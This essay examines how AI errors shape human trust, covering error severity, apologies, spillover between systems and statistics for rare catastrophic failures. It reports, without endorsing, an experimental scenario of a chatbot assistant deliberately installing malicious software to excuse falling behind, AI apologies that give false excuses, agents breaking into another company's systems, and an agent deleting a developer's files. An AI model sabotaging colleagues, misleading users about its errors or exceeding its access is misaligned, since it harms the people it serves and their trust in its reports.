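*Building Trust in AI* (Smith, Amo and Gonzalez, 2025) tested whether a good reputation protects trust in an AI system when it makes errors. More than 300 working adults read workplace scenarios about an AI system that made no errors, minor errors or major errors. The scenarios described the system either as highly competent or in neutral terms. According to the University at Buffalo's *Building trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), describing the system as highly competent increased trust and made people more forgiving of minor errors, but did not help after a major one.

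People can reasonably excuse small errors more than large ones when an agent has a good reputation, since competent systems often make small mistakes. In this experiment, though, the reputation was only a description. A long record of successful tasks might preserve trust in an agent when a description would not. The participants also imagined their reactions, as Slovic's students did.

In an experiment by Freel and colleagues, participants played either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Most saw an image classifier wrongly flag one harmless picture, and the researchers varied when this happened and how serious it was. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.03 in the groups assigned serious errors and 3.27 in those assigned trivial ones. One participant remarked that the classifier "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really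 big one". Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last.

The effect was clearest in the military version, where a serious error on the last image left trust 0.91 points lower than a trivial one did. The social media version showed no significant differences in the corresponding comparisons. How much trust users lose in a classifier can therefore depend on the job it is used for, even when its accuracy is the same.

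The evidence that an error's timing affects trust is weaker. Average trust was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last, and Freel and colleagues do not report the difference between early and late serious errors as significant. Participants who saw a late error also had no chance to see further correct answers before they rated the classifier. Some participants who saw an early error changed their minds as correct answers accumulated, and one described the classifier as going "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

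In one earlier experiment with robots, failures at the end of a task damaged trust most, while in another, severe errors at the beginning did. If a system stays the same and its errors are independent, their order is not evidence of its reliability. Order matters only if the system may be changing, because a recent failure is then better evidence of its current condition than an earlier one. Freel and colleagues warn that companies could exploit people's sensitivity to order by arranging a system's outputs to end with a success.

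### When trust and reliance come apart

People's ratings of a system can fall while they keep using it. In the classic example, participants kept relying on an engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. Overreliance was also common in the picture-memory experiment, where 63 of the 75 participants switched from a correct answer to the program's wrong one at least once.

Doubts about AI can slow people's decisions without changing them. In one experiment in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants were slower to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human, but agreed with both equally often. Fitting a model to their response times suggested that they wanted more evidence before deciding about the algorithm's advice. A hospital that counted only how often staff agreed with its software would miss this hesitation.

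The opposite happened in the experiment on apologies, where reliance fell more for the AI than for the human but stated confidence did not. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice Over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* also found a difference between judging and acting. People strongly preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but considered AI advice just as valid when they were only bystanders. A survey that asks people to evaluate AI advice may therefore overestimate how many will take it.

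People can also rely on an AI too little, rejecting advice that is correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with a sample from the United States Military Academy at West Point on easier problems, where participants could see the right answer for themselves. The rate of rejecting correct AI advice was 45.1 per cent among the public and 44.4 per cent at West Point. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The study calls this algorithm aversion, but people also ignore good advice from other people, so the rate alone doesn't show that they hold machines to a higher standard.

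Of the experiments that tracked trust after every trial, Chung and Yang's gives the best evidence that trust ratings are related to behaviour. The people whose trust stayed lowest were also the least likely to follow the detector blindly. But this compares different people, so it doesn't show that a given person checks more after a failure lowers their trust.

### Recovery and apologies

If the changes in trust that Yang and colleagues measured simply add up, about three correct suggestions repair the damage from one wrong one. That is a fast recovery, but the errors were frequent and had minor consequences, and the most a participant could earn for good performance was a $5 bonus. The result doesn't show how many good tasks it would take to regain the trust of a developer who had lost thousands of files.

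Apologies are an easier way to try to regain trust, but they have had mixed results. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Fowler, Gill and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot's routine apologies, empathetic apologies and apologies that explained the error. The 162 participants generally preferred the explanation. But people may prefer one kind of apology even if none of them increases their trust in the chatbot.

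OwnYourAI summarizes experiments that measured changes in trust. A simple apology from the AI had no significant effect on reliance or confidence. Adding a reason helped in a weight-estimation task. Reliance recovered more if the AI blamed something external, such as a lack of similar images in its data, than if it blamed its own limitations. The external excuse also worked better for the AI than for a human expert. The suggested explanation is that users think an AI's competence is fixed, so admitting a limitation gives them no reason to expect improvement.

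*Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, by contrast, reports an online study of 37 people in which AI agents that accepted blame and apologized sincerely seemed more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others. The sample was small, and the study measured impressions of the agents rather than how far people followed their advice. Users who admire an agent for taking responsibility may still be wary of its next answer.

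Even if blaming the data restores users' reliance on the AI, that reliance may not be warranted, because a program that has never seen similar images will probably fail on the next one too. A better explanation would tell users which images to be careful with, so that they could keep relying on the program for the rest. According to the summary, misleading apologies might be permissible in some circumstances, such as keeping the users of a navigation aid calm. But a false excuse leaves people relying on a system for the wrong reasons, and if they discover it, they have grounds to doubt the maker's honesty as well as the system's competence.

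Repeated failures limit how much an apology can restore trust. Kalluri cites an experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which a robot let people down three times. Neither apologies, denials, explanations nor promises fully restored its perceived trustworthiness.

*Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 32 experiments on ways of reducing algorithm aversion and found a small average benefit (an effect size of 0.23). According to *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, later work by Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were less averse to an imperfect algorithm if they had even a little control over it.

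For good performance to restore trust, people also have to keep using the system. *The guarded engagement loop*, an article on generative AI, points out that people who see a language model make mistakes can often keep using it more cautiously, rather than either trusting it or giving it up. They then still see evidence that might change their minds. But the article argues that guarded use can itself lead to worse answers. A user who gives a model only brief, low-stakes requests may get mediocre results and take them as proof that the caution was justified.

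## How one AI failure affects trust in other systems

The developer who lost 48,218 files might keep using Claude Code, but more cautiously. The loss might also change the developer's trust in Anthropic's other products, in rival companies' agents, or in AI as a whole. A change in trust in one system caused by the behavior of another is called spillover.

After one Anthropic product fails, people have the most reason to distrust the company's other products, which may run on the same model, and the least reason to distrust AI as a whole, since that term covers everything from chess programs to robotaxis.

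### Other uses and products of the same maker

People carry their opinion of an AI system from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 people used the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. Its accuracy differed between the tasks. For every 10 points participants raised their estimate of its accuracy by the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

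The study treats this as irrational, on the grounds that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That standard seems too strict, because someone who doesn't know how an AI's abilities vary should treat poor grammar as some evidence of poor travel planning. Whether they give it too much weight depends on how strongly those abilities correlate in real systems.

A failure can also affect trust in the company. According to the American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), a company can sometimes soften the reaction by stressing that an algorithm made the error and had no will of its own. But this makes the reaction worse if the algorithm seems human, learns from data, or does subjective or interactive work. Chatbots usually fit all of these descriptions, so the excuse is likely to backfire for companies that sell them.

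### From one algorithm to another

Much of the evidence on whether one maker's AI failure affects trust in other makers' systems concerns government services. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found across 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people that people generalise more widely from an algorithm's failure than from a person's.

In one of the studies, 502 people first read that American states get 35 to 40 per cent of unemployment benefit calculations wrong. Half then read that Michigan had used an algorithm for the calculations, and half that it had used a person. In both versions, a review found that most of the calculations were wrong. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or another person was to make mistakes in the same job in Arkansas. The average was 5.44 for the algorithm and 4.77 for the person.

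Longoni and colleagues think the reason is that people see algorithms as much alike, as they often see members of groups they don't belong to. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing this work at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people doing it. These ratings statistically accounted for about 70 per cent of the gap. People who did well on a 16-question test about AI generalised as much as those who did badly, so ignorance of the technology doesn't seem to be the cause.

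Another study, with 403 people, provides better evidence because it varied how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants also read that states use different contractors, whose algorithms have very little in common. They rated the Arkansas algorithm at 4.64 on average, compared with 5.28 among those who hadn't read this, and their rating for the algorithm was no longer significantly higher than the rating for a person.

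Human oversight also removed the gap. In a study of disability benefits, participants rated a second algorithm at 5.39 if it made the final decision and 4.30 if it only assisted the official who made it. The lower rating may not mean that less distrust spilled over, because an official who checks an algorithm's work should catch some of its mistakes regardless of what happened in another state.

Human oversight may also improve people's expectations of a company's system more than it improves the company's reputation. The American Marketing Association advises companies not to publicise human supervision after an algorithm's error has harmed their brand. Supervision should make another error less likely, but it also means a person should have prevented the first one.

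The main weakness of these studies is that every participant read about a failure. People may have expected more mistakes from algorithms all along, in which case the gap isn't spillover from the failure. Longoni and colleagues make a good counterargument, that a general dislike of algorithms would have persisted even when people knew the systems were different. Still, including a group that read about no failure would have tested this more directly.

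If people do generalise this way, it can harm those who need public services. In a study of 201 people who were pregnant or had young children, some read about mistakes an algorithm made with family benefits in Michigan, and others read about mistakes a person made. The first group was asked about applying for the benefits if their own state used an algorithm, and the second about applying if it used a person. The first group was less willing to apply, by about one point on a seven-point scale.

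In four experiments in different contexts, Dai, Wang and colleagues (*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, 2026) also found that people generalise AI errors more than comparable human errors, but they attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people think all AI systems are alike, a developer should show how its system differs from the one that failed. If they think AI can't learn, the developer should show what it changed after the failure.

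Distrust of one algorithm may spread to others that do unrelated work. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) studied people who used several algorithms for different prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed poorly, they became less willing to use the others, according to the summary in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*.

### An assistant that sabotages its office

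In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) studied deliberate harm instead of mistakes. In their first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant disrupted its colleagues' work by deliberately installing malicious software so that it would have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it did nothing wrong and followed standard procedure to install software it needed. Participants then rated how likely chatbot assistants or human assistants in general were to act immorally.

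In the second experiment, 684 people read almost the same story, but the assistant was named Ezal, and the readers rated AIs in general and humans in general. The table shows the average rating, from 1 to 7, of the group the assistant belonged to.

| Group | After the harmless story | After the sabotage | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
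| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, the sabotage damaged the reputation of both kinds of assistant. The damage was greater for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In the second, the AI's sabotage made people think worse of AIs in general, while the human's sabotage barely changed their opinion of humans in general.

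Manoli and colleagues call the second result a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are. But people may also reasonably learn more from one case of sabotage by an AI, because they know much less about what AIs do and already know that some humans sabotage their employers. Even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally than humans in general.

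The second experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the name, the broader groups or rating both groups together made the difference. It also measured moral judgments rather than trust, and someone who thinks badly of AIs may still trust one to check a spreadsheet.

### A result that points the other way

People's experience with one person also affects how much they trust the next, and bad experiences have the larger effect. *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes 21 studies by Annabelle Roberts, Emma Levine and Jane Risen with nearly 12,000 people. In ten of the studies, participants played games for cash with one partner and then decided whether to trust a different one. The others used everyday situations, such as lending something to a neighbour. Dealing with someone untrustworthy lowered trust in the next person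 about twice as much as dealing with someone trustworthy raised it.

The effect did not appear when people played with algorithms. Their trust didn't fall even when an algorithm kept all their money. Roberts argues that people don't lump AI agents together because they don't see dealing with them as social. That seems to contradict Longoni and colleagues, who found that people lump algorithms together more than they lump humans together.

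The two findings may be compatible because they concern different kinds of trust. Longoni's participants judged whether a second algorithm would be competent enough to avoid mistakes, while players in the games judged whether a partner would be fair. A person who keeps all the money has betrayed the other player, but an algorithm that does so may only be following its instructions.

An earlier experiment by the economist Frederik Schwerter and a co-author supports this reading. People were much more willing to trust after good social experiences than after bad ones, but the difference disappeared when the researchers removed the social element. They also found that rational learning could not explain the effect, which may therefore depend partly on how it feels to be treated well or badly by another person.

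Chatbots that converse and remember their users' names may seem more social than an algorithm in a money game. If so, a user who feels betrayed by one chatbot might be warier of the next. None of these experiments tested that.

### When a failure is evidence about another system

When one AI system fails, it is reasonable to trust a second one less if the failure came from something they share, such as a base model, a training method or a supplier. If they have nothing relevant in common, the failure is evidence only about the first system.

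Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that one agent has a dangerous fault, and then a second agent fails because of the same kind of fault. Assume that if the fault came from something the two agents share, the first agent has it too. If they share a base model, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the fault came from it, the chance that the first agent is faulty rises to 55 per cent. If they share only a training method, and there is a 10 per cent chance that this was the cause, it rises to 19 per cent. If they share nothing relevant, it stays at 10 per cent.

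These percentages are invented, but the mechanism they illustrate is real. Developers often build products by adapting someone else's base model, and a defect in that model is likely to carry over into many of those products. Developers can sometimes correct or block an inherited fault, so a shared base model is a reason to suspect that a product has the same fault, but it doesn't prove it.

Hiring is one area where organizations can share an AI supplier. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) points out that if many employers use the same algorithm to screen applicants, a candidate's prospects depend on all of those employers together. If the algorithm wrongly rejects an applicant at one company, that applicant has good reason to expect the same from the others.

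Even models from different makers can have similar weaknesses. *We're All Wrong in the Same Places* compares more than 350 AI models. When they failed, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. The best models agreed on wrong answers more often than weaker ones.

This doesn't show how often one model fails when another does, so a user can't use it to judge how much to distrust the second model. But it is a reason not to rely too much on a second model's opinion. A user might compare two models' answers and look more closely only when they differ. If both models are wrong, this check would miss the error about 60 per cent of the time instead of 33 per cent.

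The participants in Longoni's studies had less reason to generalise than these examples suggest. American government agencies hire different contractors or build their own systems, so two states' algorithms are unlikely to be similar. But people who know nothing about the suppliers can't rule out a common one, so some of the participants' suspicion was reasonable until they learned the systems were different.

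The same question arises when AI agents work in teams. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how much agents checked their partners' work. The more capable models checked a proven partner roughly 60 to 85 per cent less. After a single failure they checked more again, but some focused on the teammate that had failed while others became more cautious towards the whole team. Checking everyone makes sense if the teammates all run on the same model and the model may be at fault, but it wastes effort if the failed agent had received a corrupted file.

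### Who pays for the lost trust

Spillover leaves developers with too little incentive to prevent failures, because each one bears only part of the cost when its failure reduces trust in the others. Suppose a serious failure would cost its developer $40 million in lost business and other developers $60 million. A $5 million precaution would lower the chance of such a failure by 10 percentage points. On average, it would prevent $10 million in losses across the industry, but only $4 million of that would be the developer's own, so a developer that cared only about profit would not pay for it.

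This is an argument for common standards, whether the industry agrees on them or a government imposes them. If every developer has to take the precaution, each pays for its own and benefits from everyone else's. The argument holds even when the public's suspicion is unfair, because developers still lose business to it.

Developers may instead gain from a competitor's failure, because some customers who leave a discredited company will go to its rivals. If the other developers in the example gained $15 million instead of losing $60 million, the failure would cost the industry only $25 million. The developer that failed would still lose $40 million, so it would have more reason to avoid failure than the industry's losses alone would justify.

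A failure can reduce the total number of customers while sending some of the rest to rivals. Waymo kept expanding after California suspended Cruise's licence. It may have gained customers from Cruise's failure, or lost some because of it but won more for other reasons.

One of Longoni and colleagues' studies suggests that it matters whether people see a failure as the company's or the technology's. They told 299 people about wrongly calculated benefits and blamed an algorithm, a person or a company. Participants then rated how likely another of the same kind was to fail, with averages of 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another company. A developer is therefore at more risk from the headline "AI deletes files" than from one that blames a named rival. But again, no one read about a company without a failure, so the study can't show whether a rival's failure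 would improve its competitors' reputation.

Research on brands has found that a scandal does more harm to competitors if the company or the fault is typical of the industry. A scandal over Burger King's hamburger meat, for example, could lower people's opinion of Wendy's. A failure by OpenAI, whose chatbot is many people's standard example of AI, might do more damage to other developers than a failure by an obscure start-up.

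Developers can also try to protect themselves by stressing how their systems differ from the one that failed. This worked on Longoni's participants, who had no reason to doubt what they read. A developer's own claim that its system is different is weaker evidence, especially if the developer and its rival buy their base models from the same company.

Common standards could, in one respect, make distrust spread more easily from one AI system to others. If a certified system fails, people may reasonably question every other system with the same certificate. A standard is more useful if the body that runs it can find out why a system failed and say whether the others have the same weakness.

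### What public opinion shows

In August 2026, Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* reported that surveys in Europe and the United States had found the public more wary of AI than impressed by it. The distrust extended to the technology executives who promote it. Yet people have adopted generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet, according to Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*. People can rely on a system even when they don't trust it.

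Trust in AI and use of it tend to go together across countries. In Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report*, India and Nigeria ranked highest in 2025 for both trust in AI and deliberate use of it at work, while Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic were fairly low in both. Trust may encourage use, but use may also build trust, or something else, such as the state of the job market, may affect both.

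Between 2024 and 2025, several measures of opinion about AI rose sharply in Indonesia, while trust and excitement fell noticeably in some other countries. The changes should have been more alike if a few well-known failures were driving opinion everywhere, so local news and experience probably matter too.

A fall in trust would not show that trust is easier to lose than to gain, because people may hear more bad reports than good ones. If each good report raised trust by one point and each bad one lowered it by one point, four good reports and six bad ones would lower trust by two points. Newspapers' preference for bad news could therefore cause a decline by itself.

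Surveying the same people shortly before and after a serious incident would be a better test. No one appears to have published such a survey about July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The surveys that Euronews described came out about a month later, but low trust in August may predate the incident. To measure spillover, pollsters would also need to ask separately about OpenAI, its rivals and AI in general.

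In an experiment reported in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) gave 1,491 Americans short articles about scientific advances in language, medicine and personal relationships. Half read about AI advances and half about other advances, and they then rated how much they trusted each one. Trust in the AI advances was lower by 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for relationships.

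This doesn't show that news about AI lowers trust, because the researchers didn't measure trust in the advances beforehand. It also doesn't test whether trust is easier to lose than to gain, since nobody read about a failure. The articles were also rather different. The AI article on relationships was about companion chatbots such as Replika, while the other was about the brain chemistry of romantic love. People may distrust a chatbot that acts as a romantic partner without distrusting AI in general.

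People don't judge all uses of AI alike. The gap for relationships was about five times as large as the gap for medicine. In the AI Index, 44 per cent of American adults expect AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, but only 24 per cent expect one on schools. Participants in Longoni's studies judged two algorithms that did the same job, so the similarity was obvious, but a companion chatbot's failure may do much less to reduce trust in a program that screens for cancer.

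## Combining rare severe failures with frequent successes

People usually summarize an AI system's reliability by its success rate, the share of tasks it completes correctly. A success rate counts every failure equally, so it can rank two systems in the wrong order.

Suppose a large company tests two AI systems, A and B, and each pays a million invoices. Most errors cost $5 to fix, but System B sends one payment of $10 million to a fraudster, and the company never recovers the money.

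| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors costing $5 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Errors costing $10 million | 0 | 1 |
| Success rate | 98% | 99.8% |
| Total loss | $100,000 | $10,010,000 |
| Average loss per task | $0.10 | $10.01 |

B failed about a tenth as often as A, and its failures cost the company 100 times as much in total. The roughly 18,000 additional tasks that B completed correctly would make up for the loss only if each earned the company about $550.

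### What one severe failure establishes

The averages describe what happened in the trial, which may have been unlucky for B or lucky for A. To choose a system for next year, the company needs to know how often each one tends to fail severely.

Start with A's clean record. If a system fails severely at a rate of p per task, and one task doesn't affect the next, the chance of getting through n tasks without a severe failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is very close to e^(−np). The highest rate that fits a clean record reasonably well is the one that would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

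e^(−np) = 0.05

np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

An AI system that completes a million tasks without a severe failure could still have a true severe-failure rate as high as about 3 per million. Statisticians get this 95% upper confidence bound from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of tasks.

By the same reasoning, B's one severe failure in a million tasks is compatible with a true rate between roughly 0.03 and 5.6 per million, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A's long-run loss could be anywhere from $0.10 to about $30 a task, and B's from about $0.30 to $56.

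These ranges overlap so much that A's clean record doesn't show that A is safer. If the two systems had the same severe failure rate, a single failure would be equally likely to come from either, while five failures would all come from B only 1 time in 32. The trial does show that A makes more small errors, but that difference is worth only 9 cents a task.

The company still has to choose, and it can improve its estimates by using what it knew before the trial. Suppose similar systems have had one severe failure in a million tasks, and the company gives that experience the same weight as its own trial. Its estimate is then one severe failure in two million tasks for A and two in two million for B. The expected loss per task is $5.10 for A and $10.01 for B. A is still the better choice, but B's expected loss is now about twice A's instead of 100 times.

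### How much testing a low failure rate requires

The rule of three also gives the amount of testing needed to support a claim of safety. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails severely less than once in 100 million tasks, a developer must run it on 300 million tasks without a severe failure.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) contains this calculation for driverless cars. The rates for American drivers were then 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table shows how far driverless cars would have to travel to support three claims.

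| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 per cent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

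In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, Derek Jones (2025) called the figure of 400 years for 8.8 billion miles silly, because nothing limits a company to 100 cars. Jones calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. The objection to the number of years is fair, but driving a fleet that size would no longer be a test before release. Measuring the death rate that precisely also takes about 96 deaths, which is how many people would die over 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers.

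Software engineers had faced this problem earlier. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the requirement that critical systems on airliners fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later recalled, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that requirements of this kind had prompted the paper. For a single critical system, that rate still allows about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

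Littlewood and Strigini concluded that someone who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should give it just a 50 per cent chance of running for another t hours without failing. An observer would therefore have to watch a billion hours of perfect operation, or about 114,000 years, before giving the program an even chance of another billion hours without failure. By the same formula, someone who knew nothing about System A except its million clean tasks should put the chance of a severe failure in the next million at 50 per cent.

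Finding and repairing faults helps less and less as a program improves, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures less than quadrupled. A repair can also introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and they saw no way to gain confidence that it hadn't except through another long run without failure.

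A good development process provides some further evidence, though less than its users may hope. If all ten products made with a method have succeeded, and there is no other evidence about the method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only an 11 in 12 chance that the next product will succeed.

Later work tries to make better use of what engineers know before road testing. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only beliefs that earlier evidence supports, such as being 90 per cent sure that the car meets its target. Many complete sets of starting beliefs fit that statement, and the calculation uses the one that leads to the least confidence after testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem and reduced the required distance without a death from 275 million miles to 69 million.

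The method is stricter once people have died. After 43 deaths, it required 10 to 20 times as many miles of driving as other methods to support a claim that autonomous vehicles were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, because it avoids those methods' unintentionally optimistic starting assumptions.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high initial confidence could make the amount of testing feasible, but adds that each version of the software needs some road testing. Reducing the testing is justified only to the extent that evidence supports the initial confidence. Strigini made the same point in the exchange with Derek Jones, saying that how confident people can be after seeing a system run safely depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand.

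### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles come close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's table, but they do not establish that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The 275 million miles would have to be free of deaths, and Waymo's published comparison puts deaths and serious injuries in one category. The calculation also assumes a single unchanging system, whereas Waymo updates its software. The benchmark is wrong for this purpose too, because it averages all American roads, including freeways and country roads.

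Waymo has a practical reason to combine deaths with injuries. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed article covering the first 56.7 million miles, used outcomes common enough to test statistically at that distance, and deaths alone were too rare to be included.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes, as a group, than human drivers would. Waymo's record contains about three, which is compatible with a long-run average of between 0.6 and 8.8 over the same distance. Even 8.8 would be 85 per cent fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers. Chance matters less in the comparison of all crashes with injuries because the numbers are larger, about 180 for Waymo against about 1,020 expected of human drivers.

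The figures for single cities are harder to interpret. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, Austin or Los Angeles, and reports a 100 per cent reduction in each, but the rule of three shows how much these three records differ.

| City | Miles driven | Serious crashes per million miles, human drivers | Highest rate compatible with Waymo's clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |
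| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The cars are clearly better than the human benchmark in Los Angeles and probably better in Austin. They could still be worse in Atlanta, because human drivers would have about a 15 per cent chance of covering the same distance there without a serious crash. The results from the other cities are some evidence about Atlanta, since the cars run on much the same software.

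Minor crashes need a separate comparison because people don't report many of theirs. Around half of all crashes by human drivers go unreported, as do a third of crashes with injuries, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. But for a long time, driverless-car companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. In 41 per cent of the collisions Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by even one mile an hour. Comparing all reported crashes would therefore make Waymo look worse than it is, and most of the crashes counted would be scrapes that have little to do with whether the cars kill people.

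In September 2026, Waymo called its data "unequivocal", which is nearly true for injuries on city streets. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts had reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Even on those roads, the published comparison can't show whether the cars reduce deaths, or by how much.

### Four ways to combine harms

To rank the systems, the company with the invoices has to decide how many small errors are as bad as one disaster, even if it has good estimates of how often each kind of failure happens.

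The simplest method is to calculate the expected loss by multiplying the probability of each failure by its cost and adding the results. A company that processes many millions of invoices can expect its actual losses to be close to the expected loss. If it regularly chooses systems by another rule, it will probably lose more money.

That argument is weaker when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the failures of AI agents as heavy-tailed, with most of them harmless and some catastrophic. Suppose a system loses $10 million once in a million tasks, $100 million once in 10 million and $1 billion once in 100 million. Each size of loss adds $10 a task to the expected loss, for a total of $30. A trial of a million tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of including neither of the larger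 losses, so a company that saw only one $10 million loss would estimate the expected loss at $10 a task. If losses ten times larger were only five times rarer, each step up in size would add twice as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total would depend mostly on the largest loss the company thought possible.

Calculating expected loss also requires measuring different harms in the same unit. Money works for misdirected payments, but it is a poor measure of a death or a leaked medical record. Governments put a monetary value on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide which roads to improve. This helps them spend a budget sensibly, but it doesn't make it acceptable for a company to cause a death if it can pay that amount.

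A second method gives catastrophes extra weight. If a $10 million loss would bankrupt a firm, that loss is much worse than two million losses of $5, although the totals are equal. Counting the large loss three times raises B's figure to $30.01 a task and leaves A's at $0.10. People reason similarly when they pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

Nobody knows how much extra weight to give severe failures, and too much leads to worse choices. For example, one driverless bus system might kill 12 people a year in separate crashes, while another might kill 10 a year in a single crash. Anyone who counted each death in the large crash three times would choose the first system, and two more people would die each year.

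The company could instead set a hard limit on severe failures, as aviation regulators do, and compare average losses only among systems that stay below it. No number of correctly paid invoices could then make up for an unacceptable risk of disaster. A limit is also easier to explain to the public than a weight, and harder for a developer to bargain away.

But a limit is hard to enforce when failures are rare. If the company allows one severe failure in 10 million tasks, it needs 30 million tasks without one to confirm that a system complies, and its trials covered only a million each. It then has to decide whether a system without enough evidence passes or fails, which may matter more than where it sets the limit. A limit can also lead the company to keep a worse alternative. If human clerks misdirected a $10 million payment twice in a million invoices, rejecting B for doing so once and keeping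 the clerks would double the number of these errors.

The last option is to publish a profile of separate scores and let users combine them. A bank that holds every large payment for a day might lose nothing from an error that costs another firm $10 million. Each can work out its own expected loss from separate scores, but not from a single one. Buyers still have to weigh A's better record on severe failures against B's better record on small ones, and a salesperson can quote whichever score looks best.

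These methods work better together than alone. A developer can publish the number of tasks and the number of failures at each severity level. The buyer can set a limit for harms it could not recover from or justify, and compare that limit with the top of the plausible range instead of the best estimate. Expected loss is then a sensible way to choose among the systems that pass. Extra weight is most useful for losses that are serious but below the limit.

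### Scoring AI agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) combine a profile with a hard limit. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general office-style tasks and simulated airline customer service. Their 12 measures cover consistency, robustness to changed conditions, how well a model predicts its own failures, and safety.

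Agents with the same success rate can differ in consistency, which is measured for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose two agents both succeed 80 per cent of the time. One always solves the same four tasks out of five, so it scores 1. The other solves every task on four attempts out of five, so it scores 0.36. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but they have to check everything the second one does.

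Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. Over 24 months, that score improved only slightly, even though the models became much more accurate. They leave safety out because an average would hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and catastrophically the other 1 per cent. They recommend treating any decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit.

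The safety score has its own problem with severe failures. It is 1 minus the probability of a violation times the average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25, a moderate one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. If the invoice systems' $5 errors were minor violations and the $10 million error a severe one, the scores would be:

- System A: 1 − 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.995
- System B: 1 − (2,000 × 0.25 + 1) ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.9995

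B would score higher on safety because a loss two million times as large counts as only four times as bad on this scale. Rabanser and colleagues also count violations separately at each level of severity. Those counts would show B's disaster, and they are more useful than the safety score for heavy-tailed harms.

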